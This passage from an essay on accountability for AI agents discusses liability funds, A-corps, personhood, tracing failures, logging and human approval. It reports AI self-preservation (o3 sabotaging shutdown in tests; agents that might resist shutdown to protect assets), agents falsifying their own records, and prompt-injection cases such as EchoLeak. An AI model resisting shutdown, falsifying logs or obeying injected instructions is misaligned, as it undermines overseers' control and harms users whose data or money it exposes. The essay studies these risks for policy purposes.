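The main precedent for this view is maritime law. If a ship causes damage and its owner does not answer the claim, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the victim. This works even when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, because the ship is in the harbour.

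Leibo and colleagues take another idea from Roman law, under which a slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for an enslaved person to use in business. The owner's liability for that business was limited to the value of the fund. They suggest a "digital peculium", registered capital or insurance that an agent must have to cover the damage it may cause.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, and anything done with that certificate would count as the company's act. The A-corp could not avoid liability by arguing that one of its agents had exceeded its authority. If a task involved dozens of short-lived copies of several models, the victim would not have to work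 out which copy made the mistake.

If the trading company had hired an A-corp to do its accounts, it would still owe the supplier $9,400. But it would have one identifiable business to recover the loss from, even if that business had used agents from three developers.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving future AI systems that match or outperform people at most work the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, mainly to prevent a catastrophic conflict between such systems and people. They describe the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better by cooperating but each has reason to strike first. An AI system whose goals differ from its owner's can expect to be switched off or reprogrammed, so the threat of further punishment barely deters it. If it could own things and trade, it would have something to lose,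 and both sides could gain more from years of exchange than from a fight.

All these authors rely on the idea that a penalty works only on something with a stake in the outcome.

### An agent with a $50,000 fund

Suppose the accounts agent may not make payments unless it has $50,000 in a registered account. The trading company provides the money, and an independent administrator pays valid claims from it. When the agent pays the fraudster, the administrator sends the supplier $9,400. The supplier gets its money quickly and does not have to sue. The company has to refill the account, so it bears the loss, as it would have anyway.

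Now suppose the fraudster uses the same trick with ten suppliers' invoices before anyone notices. The losses come to $94,000, which is $44,000 more than the fund holds. If the suppliers share the fund equally, each gets $5,000 and is $4,400 short. If the administrator pays claims in the order they arrive, the first five suppliers recover their full losses, the sixth gets $3,000 and the other four get nothing.

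If the fund sets a minimum for the company's liability, the company has to pay the missing $44,000. If it works like the Roman *peculium* and caps that liability, the suppliers lose the money. A cap might not apply to debts under the company's own contracts, which would protect these suppliers but not strangers harmed by the agent, who would have no such contract.

A cap also weakens the company's reason to be careful. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an error that costs strangers $500,000, and a check costing $2,000 would prevent it. The expected harm is $5,000, so the check is worth paying for. But if the company can never owe more than $50,000, its expected loss is only $500, and it saves money by skipping the check.

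Arbel and colleagues would generally give an A-corp's owners limited liability, partly to encourage people to use the form, but the owners would remain liable for their own negligence. Courts could also "pierce the corporate veil" and make owners pay personally if they had given the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide fraud.

That protection can be weak. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi hit a pedestrian in New York. It belonged to one of ten companies that the same man allegedly controlled, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. The state's highest court ruled that he could not be made to pay personally merely because each company had so few assets and so little insurance. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be stricter with A-corps, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

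It is less clear that the fund would deter the agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty can deter an AI system that does not fear it, as long as the system can recognise that it needs money and computing power to reach its goals. This might work for an agent that runs a business for years. But the accounts agent finishes its run in three minutes, and as DeBardeleben notes, language models often carry nothing over from one call to the next unless engineers arrange it. Here the fund would mainly influence the company that refills it. If an insurer provided the money instead, it could refuse cover until the company agreed to confirm new bank details by phone.

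### Can the agent itself be to blame?

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List tentatively argues that AI systems, like organisations, could be morally responsible. An organisation can have goals and make decisions that are not simply those of any one member. List thinks it can be responsible in its own right if it can judge right from wrong, has the relevant information and controls what it does. He thinks the same of an AI system that met those conditions.

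The idea has a familiar parallel in how people blame companies. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it, but a later manslaughter trial collapsed and no individual went to prison. Many people would say the company was to blame, and that blaming it means more than blaming each of its employees a little.

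In the invoice example, the agent controlled the payment and could have looked for better information about the bank details. It is much more doubtful that it could judge right from wrong in the sense List requires. Even if it could, it was deceived, so at most it was careless. Blaming it would not get the supplier paid. List's view would matter more if a machine knowingly did something terrible and no human could fairly be held responsible, because holding the machine responsible could then fill the gap.

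One weakness of the comparison with organisations is that a company is run by people, who can feel ashamed, apologise and change how it works. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) similarly argues, about legal status, that a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to people, while an AI system's behaviour may be opaque even to its makers. List himself does not rely on moral responsibility alone. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers had built them to work as moral agents, or if some person or organisation had taken on the liability, or both.

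### A shield for the people behind the agent

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, for, and by the People*, give the best-known argument against making AI systems legal persons. They warn that people could use such a system as a liability shield. The system would take on the risks while the people behind it kept the profits, so a victim could win in court and collect nothing.

One of their examples is the International Tin Council, which governments set up as a separate legal person to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985 with enormous debts. English courts held that the debts belonged to the council alone, so its creditors could not make the member governments pay, even though those governments had directed it.

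Chesterman applies the objection to self-driving cars. If a car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay the damages, even though the car owns nothing. He concludes that most legal systems could give AI systems personhood but that none should do so now.

Supporters can reply that they are not proposing agents without assets. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) takes the danger of a liability shield seriously but notes that lawmakers could combine personhood with compulsory insurance or human oversight. This answers part of the objection, but the $50,000 example shows that much depends on the size of the fund and whether the owner must pay the rest.

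The two sides are closer than they may seem. Chesterman would accept corporate structures for AI systems if they were needed, provided that any limit on liability was transparent and followed the usual rules for companies. He also wants financial security for potential harm. An A-corp with adequate capital and a named owner would largely meet these conditions. The two sides still disagree over whether people should be able to limit their losses when an agent harms a stranger. Bryson and her co-authors have the stronger case, because the stranger never agreed to the limit and the owner chose how much money to put in.

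### "Electronic persons" and state laws against AI personhood

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots. In the long run, the most sophisticated ones might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The non-binding resolution also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund among the options. Mady Delvaux, the member who drafted the report behind the resolution, compared the status to a company's.

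In 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, arguing among other things that it overestimated what robots could do. The Commission did not take up the idea. By October 2020, the Parliament had changed its position and stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.

Several American states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred personhood for AI, animals and features of the environment in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would go further by stopping AI systems from owning property or serving as company managers.

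According to soniafpearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Argentine President Javier Milei proposed in 2026 that AI agents should be able to own and manage companies and bear responsibility for them.

A ban on AI personhood may not stop an AI system from running a company, because the company is already a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that existing laws on limited liability companies allow this. The owners could write an operating agreement that gives legal effect to an algorithm's decisions. Ohio's bill addresses this possibility more directly than a general ban does.

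### What an agent might do to protect its money

Anything that gives an agent a reason to behave well may also give it a reason to hide its mistakes or resist being switched off. This is why DeBardeleben fears that punishment could turn "a delegation problem into an evasion problem". If the accounts agent cared about its $50,000, it might leave the changed bank details out of its report.

Some evidence supports this worry. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that, once shut down, they would never run again. These were artificial tests of an older model and did not involve money. Even so, they make it hard to assume that an agent with assets would accept being switched off.

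Arbel and colleagues reply that an A-corp could reduce the problem. Engineers could shut down one copy of a model while the company, its money and its contracts survived, so an agent that cared about the company would have less reason to resist. An agent with a lawful way to gain resources would also have less to gain by stealing them. They admit that the solution is incomplete, since a copy might also care about its own survival.

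An opinion article in Undark (2026) says that the human owner must have an absolute right to pause or disable an agent without bargaining with it. This right is compatible with a fund for victims, because an insurer can pay the supplier whether or not the agent knows the policy exists. Lawmakers could therefore require compensation without trying to give the agent something to lose.

### Agents that nobody controls

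The case for legal standing is strongest when there is no owner to sue. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a rule that owners are always liable does not help the victim. Owners can also hide behind shell companies, and some software has so many contributors that nobody clearly controls it. The Harvard proposal based on medieval animal law would class the most dangerous agents of this kind as wolves.

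Leibo and colleagues would let a court treat such an agent much like a ship whose owner has not appeared. The court could seize the agent's money to pay the victim and cancel the registration that allows it to do business. But unlike a ship, an agent can copy itself, so it might start again under a new name, as some company directors do when they close an indebted firm and open another. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest that the companies providing the underlying models check agents' credentials and refuse service to those under sanction.

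Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to act in public only through a registered A-corp with a human owner. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, much as banks check their customers' identities. They argue that voluntary registration would not be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to check for registration first, and criminals would prefer to stay anonymous.

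Opponents of personhood have a good answer to part of this. Without making agents legal persons, a government able to enforce such a registry could also require every agent to have an owner and an insurer, and order an agent's servers shut down if either disappeared. Courts can already seize a ship without giving it rights, and a similar power over an agent's bank account might be enough.

Either approach works only if there is money to seize. An agent that has lost its owner is unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily, so the law would have to require insurance while somebody still controlled the agent.

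## Can a harm be traced to one step and one party?

Several of the six views depend on how well people can trace a harm. If companies must answer for their agents, somebody has to work out whose agent or decision did the damage, at least when more than one company was involved. Supporters of built-in accountability want organisations to keep traces because they expect investigators to learn from them. People who believe in responsibility gaps expect tracing to fail, or to succeed without finding anyone who deserves blame.

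Tracing a harm can mean three tasks. The first is to find the step that caused the failure, which in the invoice case was probably the edit to the supplier's bank details. The second is to find who controlled that step. The developer trained the model that made the edit, and the trading company let the model edit the supplier register without any rule about bank details. The third is to decide who should answer for the loss.

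The supplier can claim its $9,400 without these answers, but the company would need them to recover the money from the developer, and a stranger might need them before suing anyone.

### How much did each factor contribute?

The simplest test of a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. By this test, nobody causes the victory in an 11–0 election, because changing any one vote would leave the winner the same. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that handles such cases. They count the fewest other things that would have to change before a factor became decisive. If that number is *k*, the factor's degree of responsibility is

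1/(*k* + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote already decides the result, so each of the six winning voters scores 1. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

Six scores of 1 add up to six, so the scores are not shares of blame. Suppose the trading company had told a clerk to phone suppliers about new bank details and had set up a program to hold payments to new accounts. Either check would have stopped the fraud, but both failed. Each failure scores 1, because the payment would not have happened without it. If five such checks had failed, all five would score 1. On this measure, each party's responsibility stays the same as more people fail, whereas scholars of many hands worry that it thins out. The Accountability Horizon theorem, by contrast, requires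 shares that add up to 100%.

A factor scores lower when another could have taken its place. If the fraudster had sent two forged emails, and either one alone would have convinced the agent, each email would score 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern's measure seems to match ordinary judgement fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on how people assign responsibility within groups. A version of the measure predicted people's answers better than the simple test of whether the result would have happened anyway.

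The measure assumes that all the relevant facts are known, but people act without knowing them all. Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, roughly the responsibility a person could have expected to bear given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

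If the company in the invoice case knew that one request in 500 was forged and still skipped the phone call, its degree of blame would be only 0.002, which is odd because a $5 call was well worth making. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and acknowledge that moral judgements need both. Their numbers help describe how a harm came about, but somebody still has to judge whether anyone was careless.

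The scores also depend on how much detail the investigator has. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. An investigator who knows only that both threw would count both throws as causes, while one who knows whose rock hit first would count only Suzy's. Similarly, if two agents both try to enter the fraudster's account number and the log does not show which succeeded, both will look like causes.

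### Experiments on finding the faulty step

Reading a trace by hand is slow. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) reports that experts each needed about 31 minutes to examine a run, and the runs averaged 33 steps. Researchers have therefore tested whether AI models can do it.

Much of this research builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Human experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Language models then tried to identify both by reading the whole record at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it and choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. At best, they identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

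Newer general-purpose models still struggle with the harder part of Who&When, which consists of 58 runs by hand-designed systems. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models on these runs in *CoEvo-RSI*, and none found the right step in more than 12.1% of them.

Specialised methods do better. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) reached 34.5% on runs by hand-designed systems and 47.6% on runs by automatically assembled ones. They noticed that later steps often look worse than the error that caused them. In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page and spent later steps trying to recover. Their method scores how suspicious each step looks, then raises an earlier step's score if suspicious later steps relied heavily on it.

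The highest scores come from failures that researchers created on purpose. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs up to a chosen point, inserted an error and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, so the researchers knew which step was to blame. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 90.9% of the 6,257 text runs.

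Their method did far worse on failures that arose naturally. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 such failures from three agent systems. The table compares how often several methods found the right step on the two benchmarks. The last three rows are from Su and colleagues.

| Method | Inserted errors (Who&When Pro) | Natural failures (TraceElephant) |
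|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues' method | 90.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 72.4% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.4% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model trained for the task | 63.4% | 38.4% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Duan and colleagues trained their method on other runs from each benchmark, while Su and colleagues did not train on either benchmark. Still, all four methods lost at least 25 percentage points on natural failures.

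Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, offer a likely reason. They built a simple classifier that looks only at the wording of one step at a time, so it cannot check a step against earlier ones. On 311 runs from one system in Who&When Pro, it found the inserted error every time, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs. Inserting the errors had left marks in the text. In 310 of the runs, for instance, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps. Duan and colleagues' method also scores each step by its wording, so such marks may explain part of its 90.9%.

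On a different benchmark, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each identified the faulty turn in 54.5% of natural failures. This result is encouraging but is based on only 55 failures.

An investigator may not need to find the exact step. If each agent in a chain came from a different company, identifying the right agent would also identify the company that supplied it. Su and colleagues' own system identified the right agent in 70.8% of the TraceElephant failures. A tool this accurate could help an investigator decide where to look first, but it would pick the wrong agent in almost three cases in ten, far too often for a court to rely on it alone.

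### When experts disagree

These scores assume that each failure has one correct answer, which In and colleagues doubt. They asked three experts to examine 289 runs independently and mark every step that helped cause a failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The experts sometimes disagreed about how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one might expect them to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first.

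*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found much higher agreement. Three annotators labelled the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. Choosing one critical error is a narrower task than marking every harmful step, which may partly explain the higher agreement.

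Clear rules probably help too. If the trading company had required a phone call before any change of bank details, investigators would easily agree that the agent went wrong when it skipped the call. Without that rule, one investigator might blame the edit to the register and another the payment.

Choosing the step can also involve a judgement about roles. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check it, misses the error, Chen and colleagues blame the failed check rather than the earlier invention, because the run could still have been saved until then. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give both failures a score of 1. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the company could move the decisive step in the invoice case just by assigning an agent to check bank details, even if that agent missed the forgery.

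### From the step to the party in control

An investigator can sometimes test a suspected cause by running the task again without it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) treats this test as necessary. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, describes replays that change the model, the written instructions and the tools separately. If the replays cannot isolate one cause, the failure stays labeled "multi-cause or unknown".

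This method is useful because different parties often control the model, the instructions and the tools. Suppose the trading company replays the invoice task 100 times in a test system, and the agent pays the fraudster in 80 of the runs. Using another developer's model reduces that to five, and keeping the original model but adding a written rule about bank details reduces it to two. The developer controlled the model, and the company could have written the rule, so a careful investigation has traced the harm to two parties.

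Which of them should pay depends on what the developer promised, who could more easily have prevented the fraud, and how the law divides a loss between parties, so more replays would not settle it. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could add that both may have acted reasonably.

Replays also have practical limits. The investigator needs the same version of the model and a copy of everything the agent read, and has to repeat the run many times because the agent may act differently each time. In Chen and colleagues' tests, letting an AI investigator rerun parts of the task raised its accuracy in finding the step responsible from 30.3% to only 33.3%.

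### What a trace must hold

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator needs to find out why an agent caused harm. They group it into three categories, which apply to the invoice as follows:

| Information | Examples | What it could show about the $9,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and their times | The forged email and the edit that followed it |
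| System documentation and access | Exact model version, settings, record of recent changes | Whether an update had changed how the agent handled bank details |
| Tool information | What each tool allowed, how the agent got access, errors, the state of the tool before and after | The old and new account numbers, and any warning from the payment service |

Many logs leave out what the agent read. Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving the same AI investigator more or less of each record. With the full trace, it identified the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%. In the invoice case, a log of outputs would show the new account number but not the email it came from.

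Outsiders usually see even less. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public reports described the attack and Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders could not tell exactly why the assistant had obeyed the email without its logs, its written reasoning and details of Microsoft's defences.

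Even a complete log can mislead. Ezell and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision. Investigators of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI found that agents had falsified parts of some of their records, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. A company should therefore have separate software write the log and store it where the agent cannot change it.

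The developer's records may also be gone by the time anyone investigates. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers agreements to store nothing. Such agreements protect privacy, but they can leave investigators with no records from the developer. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for riskier work, such as financial decisions or purchases through a user's account. They also suggest keeping sensitive details out of routine incident reports and giving investigators fuller records on request.

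### Why handoffs lose the trace

Tracing a harm often fails when one company's agent passes work to another's. Suppose again that company X's agent reads the email, Y's agent updates the register and Z's agent makes the payment. Y's log may record that X's agent asked for the change, but not why. Z's log may record only a payment to the account in the register. The trading company may not know whom to ask for records.

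Investigators could use these records to follow the work from one system to the next much more easily if all three companies kept them in a common format. Srinivasan points to OpenTelemetry, a project that develops shared standards for monitoring software and has published conventions for recording an agent's actions, tool calls and decision points along a chain. But a shared format does not oblige a company to keep its records or hand them over.

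Identity is a separate problem, because a log might show that "payment-agent-3" sent the money without showing who built or ran it. Srinivasan argues that even perfect logging cannot connect a harmful action to a company unless each agent has an identity that others can verify. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which concerns reports of security incidents, also calls for records of identity and of how people and agents managed delegation.

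### Should every handoff leave a record?

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record whenever one agent hands work to another. The record would state which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Srinivasan argues that investigators cannot count on reconstructing these facts later, and cites failures to assign responsibility after harms spread through automated trading and decentralised finance.

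The proposal would make it much easier to identify the companies involved. In the invoice case, the records would show that X's agent asked for the new bank details, Y's agent entered them, and Z's agent relied on them. X could no longer claim that the change had started with Y.

But the four items would not be enough to explain the fraud. The forged email reached X's agent before any handoff, so the records might not include it. Each record should therefore also link to the evidence behind the request, which X would have to preserve. It should name both the agent's developer and the company that ran the agent, because that company may have chosen the permissions that allowed the harm.

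A requirement to record every handoff could also be expensive and intrusive. Agents may pass hundreds of small tasks to one another in a single run, and their messages can include personal data or trade secrets. Small developers would find the requirement harder to meet than large ones. Regulators could limit the full requirement to handoffs that may lead to a payment, a deletion, a disclosure of private data or another effect that is hard to undo. They would have to include earlier steps, such as the edit to the supplier register, that lead up to these effects.

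Companies would also have reasons to lose or alter records that made them look bad. If the sender and the receiver each had to keep a signed copy, an investigator could compare the two. A court could also hold it against a company if it failed to produce its copy. With those additions, and if limited to consequential work, the proposal seems worth adopting. Investigators could much more easily find out who took part and what each agent received, although people would still have to decide who should answer for the harm.

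### What evidence would settle the question?

The most useful study would examine real failures in which agents from several companies worked together. Some investigators would receive only the records that companies keep today, and others would also receive complete records of every handoff between agents. Each would independently name the decisive step, the party that controlled it and the party that should be held responsible. Researchers could then replay the failures to test whether changing that step, or something controlled by the party named as responsible, would have prevented the harm.

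If investigators with complete records usually agreed and the replays supported them, courts and companies could rely on tracing much more than current benchmarks justify. If the investigators agreed about the cause but not about who should be held accountable, more logging would not settle the dispute, and legislators or the contracting parties would have to. If they disagreed even about the cause, the responsibility-gap view would be stronger, and victims would need liability rules that do not depend on finding one faulty step.

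## Does a human supervisor make the action accountable?

Organisations often respond to worries about AI agents by naming a person to oversee them. If an employee has to approve what the accounts agent does, the supplier, the auditors or a court can question that employee. Supporters of the delegated-authority view welcome this because a person keeps control of decisions that software carries out. People who believe in responsibility gaps suspect that the company has only found someone to blame. Supporters of the results-based view object that a person who clicks "approve" all day may stop fewer mistakes than an automatic check.

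A supervisor can owe an explanation even if they had little control. Suppose the employee approved the $9,400 payment and a manager asks why. The employee could answer, "I saw nothing on the screen that gave me a reason to refuse." That is an explanation, but it reveals more about how the company designed the approval process than about the employee's judgement.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that people who operate automated systems can similarly protect the technology's reputation. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over it.

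One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, so the autopilot stopped working and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up when the correct response was to push it down, and the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to cause the problem. The two pilots' controls were not linked, and neither knew what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

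French investigators blamed a combination of causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

The pilots did make a fatal mistake, and Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. She objects to rules that treat the autopilot as having worked correctly as long as it gave the pilot the specified time to take over. If the failure lies in the handover itself, those rules leave only the pilot to blame.

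Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects operators to become crumple zones mainly when an accident is public from the start and people judge it before the facts are known.

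Experiments on blame give her argument some support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. If only one had erred, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had erred, they blamed the machine less. But in *AI as a moral crumple zone* (2020), Hohenstein and Jung found that when a conversation that used AI-suggested replies went badly, people held the AI partly responsible and their human partner less so. Neither experiment involved an agent working through a long task under supervision, so they are weak evidence about who would take the blame for a misdirected payment.

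### Four things a supervisor needs

An approval can prevent harm only if the person giving it has:

- *information* about what the agent is about to do and what will follow from it;
- *time* to consider the request and check anything doubtful;
- *competence* to recognise a bad request;
- *power* to stop the action before it takes effect.

The company could have asked the employee to approve the agent's work at three different points.

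| When the employee approves | Information | Time | Competence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Nothing about the forged email | Plenty | Enough to choose the task | Can refuse the whole run |
| Before the change of bank details | Enough, if the request shows both account numbers and the email | Enough, if the run waits for a phone call | Must know that fraudsters send such emails | Can stop the fraud |
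| After the payment | Could be complete | Too late to prevent the loss | Enough to investigate | Can only ask the bank for help |

An employee who approves the agent's task before the run cannot judge a change of bank details that nobody has yet proposed. Blaming the employee for the fraud because of that approval would make them a moral crumple zone. Review after the payment can help the company recover money or correct the agent, but it can't make the payment legitimate if the employee would have refused it.

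Only the middle approval could fairly make the employee accountable for the fraud, and only if all four conditions hold. If the company expects 200 approvals an hour, the employee has 18 seconds for each and no time to phone anyone.

### How well do people spot a bad action?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the information on the reviewer's screen matters. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send only summary totals from supplier invoices to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

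Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
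| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information seems to have helped a great deal, although the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took about twice as long as those who saw a short description. A company would notice the extra time if its staff had hundreds of requests to review.

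*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

The supervisor's competence also matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic tests, so participants could find it only by reading the code carefully or testing it themselves. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished work at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience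 with AI agents made no clear difference. For the accounts department, this suggests choosing an approver who knows about payment fraud over one who knows how to use the agent.

Participants caught half of the hidden defects when they had just seen the agent visibly fail, but only one of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The numbers are small, but an agent that is usually right may quickly make its supervisor less careful.

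### Why more prompts can mean less scrutiny

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, an employee who approves every request without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time, and will usually finish sooner than a careful colleague. Engineers call the resulting loss of attention *approval fatigue*.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most of the requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they think harder about a whole plan than about one command.

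To measure carelessness more directly, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through the session, each tester saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, which uses an AI model to review each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

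The testers and the automatic check together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. In this test, requiring human approval as well would have interrupted everyone and added very little safety.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Anthropic published them to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve every few steps does not keep them safe, but he points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety claims. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the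 user wanted.

Independent evidence also shows people approving actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven actions 40.3% of the time.

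Another group first wrote rules for which kinds of action the agent could take, had to ask about or could never take. They saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average, but approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Fewer prompts are therefore not enough to make people careful. The comparison is imperfect, because this group's "never" rules had already blocked some actions and Yan did not assign everyone at random. Some approvals may also have been sensible. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Twelve of them let it read private messages, which is harder to explain. Participants in every group reported feeling in control.

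People also supervise agents in ways that approval rates do not capture. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found developers setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that how closely software workers watch an agent depends on the risk and how much they trust the agent, but also on how busy and tired they are.

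Watching an agent closely can be tedious. In Anthropic's February study of Claude Code, the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but the longest 0.1% of its work periods lasted more than 45 minutes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to add technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These users were clearly paying attention, but the figures do not measure how often they prevented harm.

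### When the supervisor would rather not know

The supervisors discussed so far wanted the agent to behave properly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do when they can gain from an agent's misconduct. In the first experiment, 597 participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the others had a machine do it and instructed it in one of three ways.

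| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote an exact rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

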